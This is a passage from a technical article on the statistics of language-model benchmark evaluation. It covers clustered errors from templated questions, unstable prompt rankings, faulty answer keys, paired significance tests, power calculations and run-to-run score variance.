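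Qiu shows how much worse by varying only the number of templates in tests drawn from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. Every test had 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, and the same small mathematics model answered them all.

| How the 100 problems were made up | Standard deviation of the score | How often the usual 95% interval was right |
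|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.24 | 51% |

About three quarters of the variation in success was between templates, so a model that solved one version of a template usually solved the others. The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout because its formula doesn't depend on where the problems came from.

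Survey statisticians have a rule for this. With *m* questions per group and a correlation ρ between marks in the same group, the error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten versions per template and Qiu's estimate of ρ = 0.74, the factor is 2.77. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the 9.24 that Qiu measured. (The 2.65 in the top row is below 3.4 because those draws used up a large part of a small pool of templates, so the finite-population correction applies.)

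Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are enough groups. When Qiu calculated the interval by resampling whole templates, it contained the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. For 40 SWE-bench tasks from just two code repositories, the same method's interval contained the true value 53% of the time.

Groups aren't always labelled. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found that a published MBPP-based set of 533 pairs of correct and faulty programs came from only 91 distinct tasks.

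### Twenty prompts, five draws of questions

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how this noise affects a choice between prompts in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, and tested them on three small open models (Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B). They drew five random subsets of 50 questions, five of 100 and five of 200. They used the same questions for every prompt within a draw, and the models used greedy decoding, so differences between draws came almost entirely from the questions.

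The table gives the average *Spearman correlation* between the prompt rankings from two draws. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The number in brackets is how many of the five draws were won by the prompt that won most often.

| Benchmark and model | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral | 0.67 (3) | 0.81 (4) | 0.88 (2) |
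| GSM8K, Phi | 0.76 (2) | 0.89 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 0.46 (2) | 0.53 (3) | 0.67 (3) |
| MMLU, Mistral | 0.28 (2) | 0.46 (2) | 0.60 (1) |
| MMLU, Phi | 0.48 (1) | 0.68 (2) | 0.82 (3) |
| MMLU, Qwen | 0.56 (2) | 0.78 (2) | 0.86 (2) |

The correlations rise with the number of questions in every row, but agreement on the best prompt doesn't. No prompt won all five draws in any of the 18 settings. With Mistral on 200 MMLU questions, each of the five draws had a different winner. Across all settings, two draws had the same winner 19% of the time. That is more than the 5% expected if winners were picked at random, but not by enough to trust a single draw.

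Correlations can be high even when the winning prompt changes with the choice of questions. Du and colleagues explain that bad prompts reliably score near the bottom, which keeps the correlation high, while good prompts score so close together that a few questions decide their order. Method papers usually report close comparisons like these, between a new method and the best of the older ones.

Du and colleagues write that rankings are more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their figures support this only for Qwen. For Mistral and Phi, the correlation is higher on GSM8K at all three sizes. They also propose choosing the prompt with the best average after subtracting a penalty for variation between draws. On a held-out draw, the prompt chosen this way scored higher than the one chosen by plain average in six settings, lower in four and the same in eight, so the case for the penalty is weak.

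The GSM8K scores in this study are suspiciously low. The prompts chosen by average score got between 23% and 37% on the held-back draws, whereas the developers of Phi and Qwen published scores above 80% for these models. Perhaps many right answers were in a format the marking program missed. If so, some of the prompts differed mainly in how well they controlled the answer format, and the exact correlations may not carry over to a better set-up. The instability among the top-ranked prompts probably would carry over, because it only requires several prompts of nearly equal quality.

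### Benchmarks with few failures left

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the threshold at 90%, which the leading models have passed on GSM8K and HumanEval.

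*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier models already scored about 95% on GSM8K by early 2025. A model doesn't need to be large to score this high. In November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores, listed 96.06% for a compressed model with 27 billion weights. Developers have also begun to leave such tests out of their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 score in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

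Some of the remaining failures come from faulty questions or answer keys in the benchmark. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 random problems from the GSM8K test set and examined those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key. Eleven keys were wrong and nine questions were ambiguous, a total of 2%. Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 GSM8K problems to several models and inspected every one that at least one model missed. They report that 5% of the problems were faulty, but their counts show 26 removed and one relabelled, which is 9%. Sampling error is about 1.6 points for the 9% figure and 0.4 for the 2% figure, too small to explain the difference. Vendrow and colleagues probably inspected a larger share of their problems and were stricter about ambiguity. Both methods miss any faulty problem on which the models agree with the key.

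Question-answering benchmarks fared worse in the same audit. Vendrow and colleagues removed 86 of 250 questions from HotpotQA and 41 of 250 from DROP, largely because the questions had too many acceptable answers to list.

HumanEval has the opposite fault, because its tests accept some wrong programs. Farrag notes that a stricter version, HumanEval+, revealed solutions that the original tests had wrongly accepted. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that HumanEval+ keeps the same 164 problems but adds about 764 tests to each, which lets far fewer wrong programs pass.

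Faulty questions would do little harm to a comparison if they lowered every method's score by the same number of points. *From Small to Large* (2026) found roughly this pattern for medical questions. Removing 125 questions with doubtful answer keys raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and didn't change their order, except to break one tie. But a wrong key can also penalise the better solver. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a GSM8K problem with two readings, where 107 of 134 models, including every frontier reasoning model, chose the more natural reading and were marked wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found keys calculated as if percentage growth added the same amount each year. A prompt that makes a model reason more carefully will lower its score on such questions.

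Ambiguous questions can account for an entire measured effect. The original GSM-Symbolic study added an irrelevant remark to each problem, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 retest, generated 945 such problems and found a similar drop. Another model then checked whether the remarks were truly irrelevant. Only 117 problems passed, and on those the drop was at most two points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a score of 95%, the standard error on 117 problems is about two points, which rules out a 30-point drop but not a small one.

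As scores approach 100%, the standard error shrinks, but the possible gain shrinks faster. Suppose a new method halves the number of failures on HumanEval. From a starting score of 80%, failures drop from 33 to about 16, a gain of 10 points, or more than three times the standard error of the starting score. From 95%, failures drop from eight to four, a gain of 2.4 points, or only about 1.4 times the standard error.

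GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a method that scores 96% gets about 13 more right than one that scores 95%, and AFlow's lead of 0.7 points would be about nine problems. At the rate *KisMATH* found, about 26 of the problems have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. If two methods tend to answer those 26 differently, that alone could determine which one scores higher.

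## How small a gap can be detected when both methods answer the same questions?

When both methods answer the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set tends to raise or lower both scores together, so separate error bars usually overstate the uncertainty of the gap between them. The size of the overstatement depends on how often the methods succeed and fail on the same questions, which readers can't work out from the two total scores.

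### One gap, two standard errors

Suppose method A solves 412 of 500 items (82.4%) and method B solves 400 (80.0%), a gap of 2.4 points. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.70 and 1.79 points. If the methods had answered two different sets of 500 items, the variances would add, and the standard error of the gap would be √(1.70² + 1.79²) = 2.47 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a *z-score* of 0.97, below the 1.96 needed for a p-value of 0.05.

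A *paired comparison* starts from the items instead. Subtract B's mark from A's on each item, and the average of these differences is the gap. Each difference lies as far from its mean as A's mark lies from A's mean, minus the same distance for B. Squaring this and averaging over items gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the two distances. It is positive when the methods tend to succeed on the same items, and the formula subtracts it twice. Dividing the result by *n* and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap.

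For right-or-wrong marks there is a shortcut. The difference is +1 on an item that only A solves, −1 on an item that only B solves, and 0 on the rest, so its average square is the share of items on which the methods disagree. If only A solves *a* items and only B solves *b*, then

Var(A − B) = (a + b)/n − ((a − b)/n)².

Here are two ways in which A could solve 412 items and B 400.

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
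|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 372 | 398 |
| Only A solves | 40 | 14 |
| Only B solves | 28 | 2 |
| Neither solves | 60 | 86 |
| Correlation between the marks | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.65 points | 0.79 points |
| z | 1.46 | 3.0 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.8 to 5.6 | 0.8 to 4.0 |

With 68 disagreements, pairing raises z from 0.97 to 1.46, which is still too small to resolve the gap. The same two totals would be good evidence that A is better if there were only 16 disagreements. Totals of 412 and 400 are compatible with any even number of disagreements from 12 to 188, so z can be anywhere from about 3.5 down to 0.9.

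Items on which the methods agree barely help to detect a gap. Adding a thousand easy items that both methods solve would shrink the gap from 2.4 points to 0.8, but its standard error would shrink by nearly the same factor. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, test whether a compressed or accelerated model has lost accuracy. For this reason, they recommend dropping items that are unlikely to change from right to wrong or back. This let them cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative items.

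They also calculate that if a model and its compressed copy both score about 50% and disagree on about 10% of items, the unpaired formula makes the standard error of the gap about 2.2 times too large. In one of their experiments, a drop of 0.79 points, measured over several benchmarks, had a paired p-value of about 0.00002.

### McNemar's test, the sign test and the bootstrap

McNemar's test, which the statistician McNemar published in 1947, needs only the two disagreement counts:

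z = (a − b)/√(a + b)

For the two versions of the example, this gives 12/√68 = 1.46 and 12/√16 = 3.0. Papers often report the square of the result as chi-squared. The formula leaves out the small second term of the variance because that term is zero if the methods are equally good.

The *exact sign test*, also known as the exact McNemar test, uses the probabilities of fair coin tosses instead of the bell curve. If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of at least 14 heads in 16 tosses is (120 + 16 + 1)/65,536, or 0.0021. Doubling this, because B could equally have been ahead, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.004. For a split of 40 against 28, the p-value is 0.18.

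The *paired bootstrap* draws 500 items at random from the 500, with replacement, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval. Each item's two marks have to stay together in every draw, because resampling the two methods separately would give the unpaired error.

Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that the three procedures seldom disagree by much, because they estimate nearly the same variance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked them on simulated tests of 500 items. All three had false alarm rates close to the intended 5%. In simulations where the power should have been 80%, McNemar's test and the bootstrap typically detected the difference 79% of the time and the exact test 76%, so the exact test is slightly too cautious.

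The choice of test matters mainly when there are few disagreements or when the marks aren't simply right or wrong. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common rule of using the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and a chi-squared version for 25 or more. Many comparisons on HumanEval would have fewer than 25. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* specifies the chi-squared version for its comparisons on 164 problems, but the exact test would be safer when two prompts give similar results. For partial credit, such as F1 on HotpotQA, or marks that average several runs, the sign test would discard the size of each difference, so the bootstrap or the general paired standard error fits better.

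When two methods disagree on only a few items, a single item can change whether the difference is statistically significant. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success, for a gain of 35 percentage points and an exact p-value of 0.04. If the method had fixed seven and broken two, the p-value would have been 0.18.

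The exact test also sets a minimum significant lead, which readers can check from the totals alone. A lead of five items has a p-value of at least 0.06, even if the losing method solves nothing that the winner misses. A lead of six can have a p-value as low as 0.03. So in a single run, a lead of fewer than six items is never significant at the usual 0.05 level. Six items are 0.5 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.7 on HumanEval and 20 on one year of AIME. Reflexion's improvement on LeetCode, from three problems to six, is too small to be significant by this test.

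Grouped questions remain a problem in paired comparisons, because a method's advantage may be concentrated in a few groups. Kotawala gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question version of MMLU. Two models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that about 430 independent questions would be enough to detect. But the advantage came mostly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the number of questions needed to 13,600, more than the benchmark has. That estimate is rough because there were only 14 subjects. As with single scores, researchers can account for grouping by calculating clustered standard errors from the differences or by resampling whole groups.

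### How many items are enough?

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To find the number of items, n, that this requires, suppose the true gap is δ and the variance of the item-by-item differences is V. Measured gaps then follow a bell curve around δ, with a standard error of √(V/n).

A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If δ were exactly that large, half of all tests would miss it. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving δ = 2.80 × √(V/n) for *n* gives

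n = 7.85 × V/δ².

With disagreement on 13.6% of items and a true gap of 2.4 points, V is 0.135 and *n* is about 1,850, nearly four times the 500 items in the example. With disagreement on only 3.2% of items, about 430 would be enough to detect the same gap.

For a fixed number of items, the formula also gives the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true gap that a test would detect with 80% power. The table assumes one run per method and independent items.

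| Items | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one year of AIME) | none | none | none |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 4.8 points | 6.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 500 (MBPP test set) | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K test file) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 (MATH test set) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

"None" means that 30 items wouldn't give 80% power even if every disagreement favoured the same method.

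To use the table when planning a test, a researcher has to estimate the disagreement rate, and the best way is a small pilot run. Some rates have been published for compressed models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed copies, and the median disagreement rate was 7.7% on GSM8K and 14% on MMLU. Answers from two prompts that make a model reason differently may well disagree more often than answers from a model and its compressed copy.

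Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions comes from the same formula. In his example, detecting a three-point gap requires 969 questions. He makes an arithmetic error, because the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes should halve the variance, but he reduces it by only a third. The corrected figure is about 730. But Miller also assumes scores with no prediction noise. With right-or-wrong marks and 10% disagreement between the methods, detecting a three-point gap takes about 860 questions, so his advice of at least 1,000 is reasonable.

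Kotawala applied the 80% power standard to 40 real comparisons between five models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four benchmarks. None of the seven gaps of two points or less met it. Six of the ten gaps between two and five points did, as did all 23 larger ones. The standard is stricter than a significance test because it requires a z of 2.80 instead of 1.96. One pair was 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, which gave a p-value of 0.049 by McNemar's test and 0.054 by the exact test. Whether that gap is significant at the 5% level therefore depends on the test, and the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

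### Estimating the error from a published table

Published tables usually give the scores and the number of questions but not how often the two methods disagreed. Sida Wang offers a rule of thumb for such cases, based on comparisons of more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. When two scores are similar, the standard error of their difference is about the same as the standard error of one of them.

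SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Two models with equal scores fit the rule exactly if their marks have a correlation of 0.5. According to Wang, the rule works because most items are either easy or hard for models of similar ability. If the chance of success varies across items along a particular U-shaped curve, and two models have the same chance on each item, they will disagree on a share p(1 − p) of the items. At a score of 80%, that is 16%, close to the 13.6% in the example.

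Kotawala's 40 comparisons support the rule, though they also show how much individual pairs can differ from it. The paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. For individual pairs the factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose own sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

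According to Wang, when a model scores 50% on HumanEval, a gap must be about 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 in an unpaired comparison and about 8 points in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each question lowers both thresholds. A true gap exactly at the threshold would reach significance only half the time. With the same standard errors, 80% power requires a true gap of about 15 points unpaired or 11 paired. The significance threshold falls as scores rise above 50%, to about 4.6 points for a paired comparison at 90%.

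The rule's threshold is twice the standard error of the better baseline's score, calculated from that score and the number of test items. A smaller lead is unlikely to be significant. The results below are for the four benchmarks in the AFlow paper with answers marked right or wrong. They assume that "all" of MBPP and GSM8K means the test sets, and that the final test used four fifths of the items.

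| Benchmark | Items tested | Best rival's score | AFlow's lead | Lead needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 131 | 91.6 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| MBPP | 400 | 73.6 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,055 | 92.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| MATH, hardest level | 494 | 50.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The lead on MBPP is clear and the lead on MATH probably holds, but the leads on GSM8K and HumanEval are below the detection thresholds. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower. Averaging would hardly help on HumanEval if the three runs were as similar as the scores suggest, because a lead of four problems is below the six-item limit.

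Wang's rule can overestimate the error when one method builds on the other's output. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, two results from the same system had a much smaller error than the rule predicts, because one came from filtering the other's output rather than from fresh answers. Similarly, a prompting method that revises only a few of the baseline's answers will match the baseline on almost every question, so a lead of one or two points may be real even though by the rule it would count as noise. The rule can also underestimate the error, which is closer to the unpaired value on multiple-choice tests where models score little better than guessing. Wang tested the rule only on correctness scores from pairs of models and agents, so for two prompts on one model it is a first estimate, and the actual disagreement counts are better when they are available.

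### No significant difference, and differences that are too large

With 68 disagreements, the gap in the example isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 5.6 points. A might be slightly worse than B, or better by more than most papers claim for their new methods. It's therefore fair to report "no significant difference", but not that the methods perform equally well.

Even equal scores don't show that two methods behave the same way. The compressed model scored exactly the same as the original in 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

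A researcher who wants to show that two methods are practically equal needs a different test. The researcher chooses in advance a margin within which a difference wouldn't matter, such as two points either way. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true gap is above −2 and below +2. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. The example fails this test because its interval runs from −0.3 to 5.1.

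Showing that two methods perform equally well takes many questions. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The scores were 0.58 points apart, and the results differed on 17.7% of the problems. Singh calculates that showing equality within two points would take 2,730 problems. That is too few for 80% power, because the formula allows for a failure in only one of the two tests. Allowing for a failure in either gives about 3,800. Most of the public comparisons in Singh's collection (69% of the older ones and 78% of the newer) showed neither a significant difference nor equality within two points.

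A gap can be statistically significant and still be much larger than the true one. Suppose A's true lead is 2.4 points, and many teams each test it on 500 items, with the two methods disagreeing on 13.6% of them. A measured gap must be at least 3.2 points to be significant, so every team that reports a significant lead for A will overstate it. About 31% of the teams will find such a lead, and it will average about 4.3 points, almost twice the true one. If the other teams don't publish, the literature will contain only the overestimates.

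In a very weak test, even a significant result can favour the worse method. Suppose one method truly leads by one point on HumanEval and the two methods disagree on 10% of the problems. By the bell-curve approximation, about 7% of tests would give a significant result, and about one in eight of those results would favour the worse method. Every significant result would show a gap of nearly five points or more.

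Card, Henderson and colleagues made this argument for natural language processing in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), before prompting methods became common. In their worked example, a new model is two points better than the old one, and the models agree on 90% of items. In their simulations, a test with 500 items had only about 25% power to detect the difference, and significant results exaggerated the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

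They then examined GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that researchers used as a leaderboard at the time. For three of its tests, the average gain that papers claimed was well below the minimum detectable difference.

| GLUE test | Items | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
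| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Larger tests such as QNLI were adequate. Card and colleagues had to estimate the disagreement rates with a regression, because most papers reported neither significance tests nor item-level results. They estimated that about half of the reported improvements would have been significant.

They also checked their method on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for which they had the agreement rates between models. Nineteen of 143 submissions had improved enough on the validation questions to predict at least 80% power on the test questions. Fourteen of the nineteen (74%) were significantly better on the test questions, close to the predicted rate.

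### The case for publishing item-level results

The item-level scores behind a benchmark result fit in a small file, with one row per item and one column per method and run. The LM Evaluation Harness can already record these scores, and Kübler and colleagues supply a script that runs their version of McNemar's test on its output. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) provides a library that computes the gap, a confidence interval and a paired p-value from such a file in one step. In a trial on nine models' MMLU scores, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other weren't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

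Even without the file, a paper could print the two disagreement counts for each comparison. *FutureBench* (2026) does this for four prompts compared on the same 902 items, so readers can repeat its exact McNemar tests. Miller suggests publishing the standard error of each difference and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

GSM-Symbolic reported that models did worse on new versions of 100 GSM8K problems than on the originals, but it published no results for individual questions. When *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) tested those drops, it therefore had to treat the two sets of questions as unrelated. It found a significant drop for three of 25 models and a significant rise for one.

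Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, got around the problem by rerunning 20 of the models on all 5,100 questions. They compared each problem with its own variants and found a significant change for eight of the 20 models, before any correction for testing so many. That is a larger share than the unpaired tests had found, but far from the general decline in the original report. The item-level data also let them test a rival explanation, that the new versions contained larger numbers. After they allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

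Researchers still rarely publish item-level results where small differences matter most. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with item-level results for the relevant benchmarks. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) includes releasing detailed results in its checklist for people who build code benchmarks. The risk of leaking test answers is not a major obstacle, because a file of item numbers and marks contains neither the questions nor the answers.

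Item-level files can also show whether both models answered the same questions. In some of the leaderboard records that Singh collected, the original model and its compressed copy had answered different sets, so the comparison wasn't paired. Readers couldn't have known this from the published scores alone.

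## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

Rerunning a method on the same items with the same settings can change its score by a fraction of a point or by almost twenty points. The size of the change depends mostly on the number of items and on how many of them the method solves in some runs but not others. Per-item results from a single run show which items two methods disagree on, but not how many of those disagreements would recur in a second run.

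### Dividing the variance of a score

Suppose a method has a chance pᵢ of solving item *i*. Its mark on a randomly drawn item varies because some items are easier than others, and because the outcome on any one item is partly luck. By the *law of total variance*, these two contributions add up:

total variance = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of the chances is the data noise, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the prediction noise. For marks of 0 or 1, the total is always p(1 − p), where *p* is the average chance, as in the formula for a single run's standard error. Averaging R runs shrinks only the prediction part:

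variance of the score = (data variance + prediction variance/R) / n

On the earlier invented test with 60 easy items, 30 toss-ups and 10 that are too hard, a method's average chance of answering an item correctly is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Only the toss-ups have prediction variance, and they contribute 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The remaining 0.1125 is data variance.

| Runs averaged | Standard error for these 100 items | Standard error for new items |
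|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.4 |

Ten runs give a precise score for these items but barely improve the estimate for new ones.

The law also limits how much a score can vary between runs. Prediction variance can't exceed the total variance, so if chance affects each item independently, the standard deviation across runs is at most √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score of p on n items. At a score of 50%, that limit is 9.1 percentage points for 30 items and 2.2 for 500.

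### Repeated runs of the same system

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (another school competition, 40 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), using 20 seeds per model and sampling every answer afresh for each seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the largest on the two small tests. If the items are independent, the standard deviation on a 30-problem test can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the distance between the best and worst seeds. In their main results, which use ten seeds per model, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 3 and 7 points, and the largest is 8.9.

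They advise at least ten seeds for tests this small, which is enough to separate some of their models. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0 on AIME 2024, and the base model it was trained from averaged 28.7, a gap of 3.2 standard errors. Open-RS2, trained from the same base model, averaged 31.3, only 0.9 standard errors above it. These standard errors cover only the variation between reruns on the same 30 problems.

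Five runs are often too few on AIME. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, warn that two averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points. For AIME 2025, they instead generated 50 to 64 answers per problem. The warning fits the numbers above. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, two five-run averages of the same model will differ by at least 5 points about one time in five, and by at least 10 about one time in a hundred.

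Scores on larger tests vary less between runs, but still by as much as the gains many papers report. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified's 500 software-repair tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using three models and two agent programs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

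The marking can also vary between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one system on the same 95 tool-use tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If results on different tasks were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points at the average score of 69.4%. The excess may be chance, but a language model also judges the answers and writes new marking criteria for each run. If it judged more strictly on one run, scores on many tasks would fall together, and adding more tasks would not average that out.

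Prediction noise comes mainly from items the model gets right about half the time, since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o each of 41 university data-science questions 100 times. Its marks didn't vary on easy data-preparation questions. On medium-difficulty questions about charts and hard ones about supervised learning, a single run was about as likely to get full marks as to fail.

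### Ten prompting methods, thirty runs each

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of noise in prompting methods. It ran each of ten methods 30 times on each of six tasks, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The tasks were 100 Game of 24 puzzles, 100 HumanEval problems, 100 HotpotQA questions, 109 college science problems, 50 questions from a very hard expert exam, and writing 50 sonnets, each with a set rhyme scheme and three required words.

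The table gives average scores before the team repaired some prompts and answer parsers. The noise index is the variance of a method's scores between runs, relative to the spread of all results on the task.

| Method | Average score | 95% interval | Noise index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet of Agents (parallel lines of reasoning, keeping the promising ones) | 45.5 | 45 to 46 | 1.2 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 41.5 | 40 to 42 | 1.4 |
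| Reasoning via Planning (tree search with simulated outcomes) | 37.1 | 36 to 38 | 2.6 |
| Graph of Thoughts (can merge lines of reasoning) | 33.6 | 33 to 35 | 1.9 |
| Reflexion | 31.2 | 30 to 32 | 4.4 |
| ReAct | 30.4 | 29 to 31 | 4.1 |
| Chain of thought | 27.9 | 27 to 29 | 2.7 |
| Self-consistency | 22.7 | 22 to 23 | 8.1 |
| Direct question | 13.4 | 13 to 14 | 3.9 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 9.5 | 9 to 10 | 1.8 |

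Potamitis and colleagues write that Fleet of Agents, which has the highest overall score, overlaps with breadth-first Tree of Thoughts, but the intervals they print for the two methods don't overlap. Both intervals come from resampling runs, so they leave out the noise that comes from the choice of test items. For an average over six tests of these sizes, the standard error for new items could be as large as 2.3 points, so a four-point lead is less secure than the narrow intervals suggest. Three of the paper's authors also devised Fleet of Agents. The team ran all ten methods in shared code and released it, but an independent team might have tuned the other methods differently.

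The five search methods have the five lowest noise indices in their table, although they also write that search amplifies noise between runs. (Depth-first search may have a low index only because it fails almost everywhere.) Self-consistency has the highest index, even though its voting should smooth out random errors. One of their experiments does identify a source of noise within search, which is the model's own grading of partial solutions. When they replaced this grading with an exact check on Game of 24, the scores of three search methods rose and became more consistent.

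The paper's best-known figure comes from a single task, HotpotQA, where ReAct beat its nearest rival, Fleet of Agents, in only 77% of paired runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the average gap between the two methods was about 0.74 times the standard deviation of the score difference between paired runs. Averaging five runs of each method would then put ReAct ahead about 95% of the time on the same 100 questions.

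Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance of the individual marks among its sources. Differences between whole runs account for 1.2% of it, which is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 5 points. (With an average score near 30%, the variance of a mark is about 0.21, and 1.2% of that is 0.0025, the square of 0.05.) A few erratic combinations of method and task probably account for much of this share, since only nine had a standard deviation of 4 points or more. Another 24.8% of the variance remained after allowing for the task, the method, the item, how each method does on each item, and the length of the output. This remainder is mostly luck on individual items, so prediction noise makes up about a quarter of the total.

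### A test where rerunning barely helps

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. They ran two prompts, one detailed and one minimal, five times each per problem at a temperature of 0.3, for a total of 15,840 marked programs.

On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so little was left to luck. With the detailed prompt, the prediction variance of the median model was 0.34 times its data variance. Unlimited reruns would therefore divide the variance of its score by 1.34 and make its confidence interval 14% narrower, because 1 − 1/√1.34 = 0.14. For the model that varied most between runs, the interval would shrink by 23%. (These medians leave out two models with inconsistent settings.)

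The ratio of 0.34 is specific to this benchmark and this temperature. Coding agents appear to vary more. Bjarnason and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, even at temperature 0. With 500 independent tasks per run, that implies a prediction variance of at least 0.8 times the data variance.

### Why comparisons gain more from reruns

Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. At a score of 50% on HumanEval, Wang's threshold for a significant paired gap is about 8 points, but it falls to between 2 and 4 points when many answers to each problem are averaged. Averaging at least halves the threshold, compared with the 14% reduction in Zhou and colleagues' work.

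The results differ mainly because Zhou and colleagues measured the error of one score, while Wang measured the error of the difference between two scores. Temperature also explains part of the discrepancy. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise dominates at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise dominates at 0.8.

Pairing cancels the data noise that two methods share, but not the luck, because each method's answers are separate random draws. Suppose each method has data variance D and prediction variance P, and their chances of solving each item have a correlation of *r*. Then

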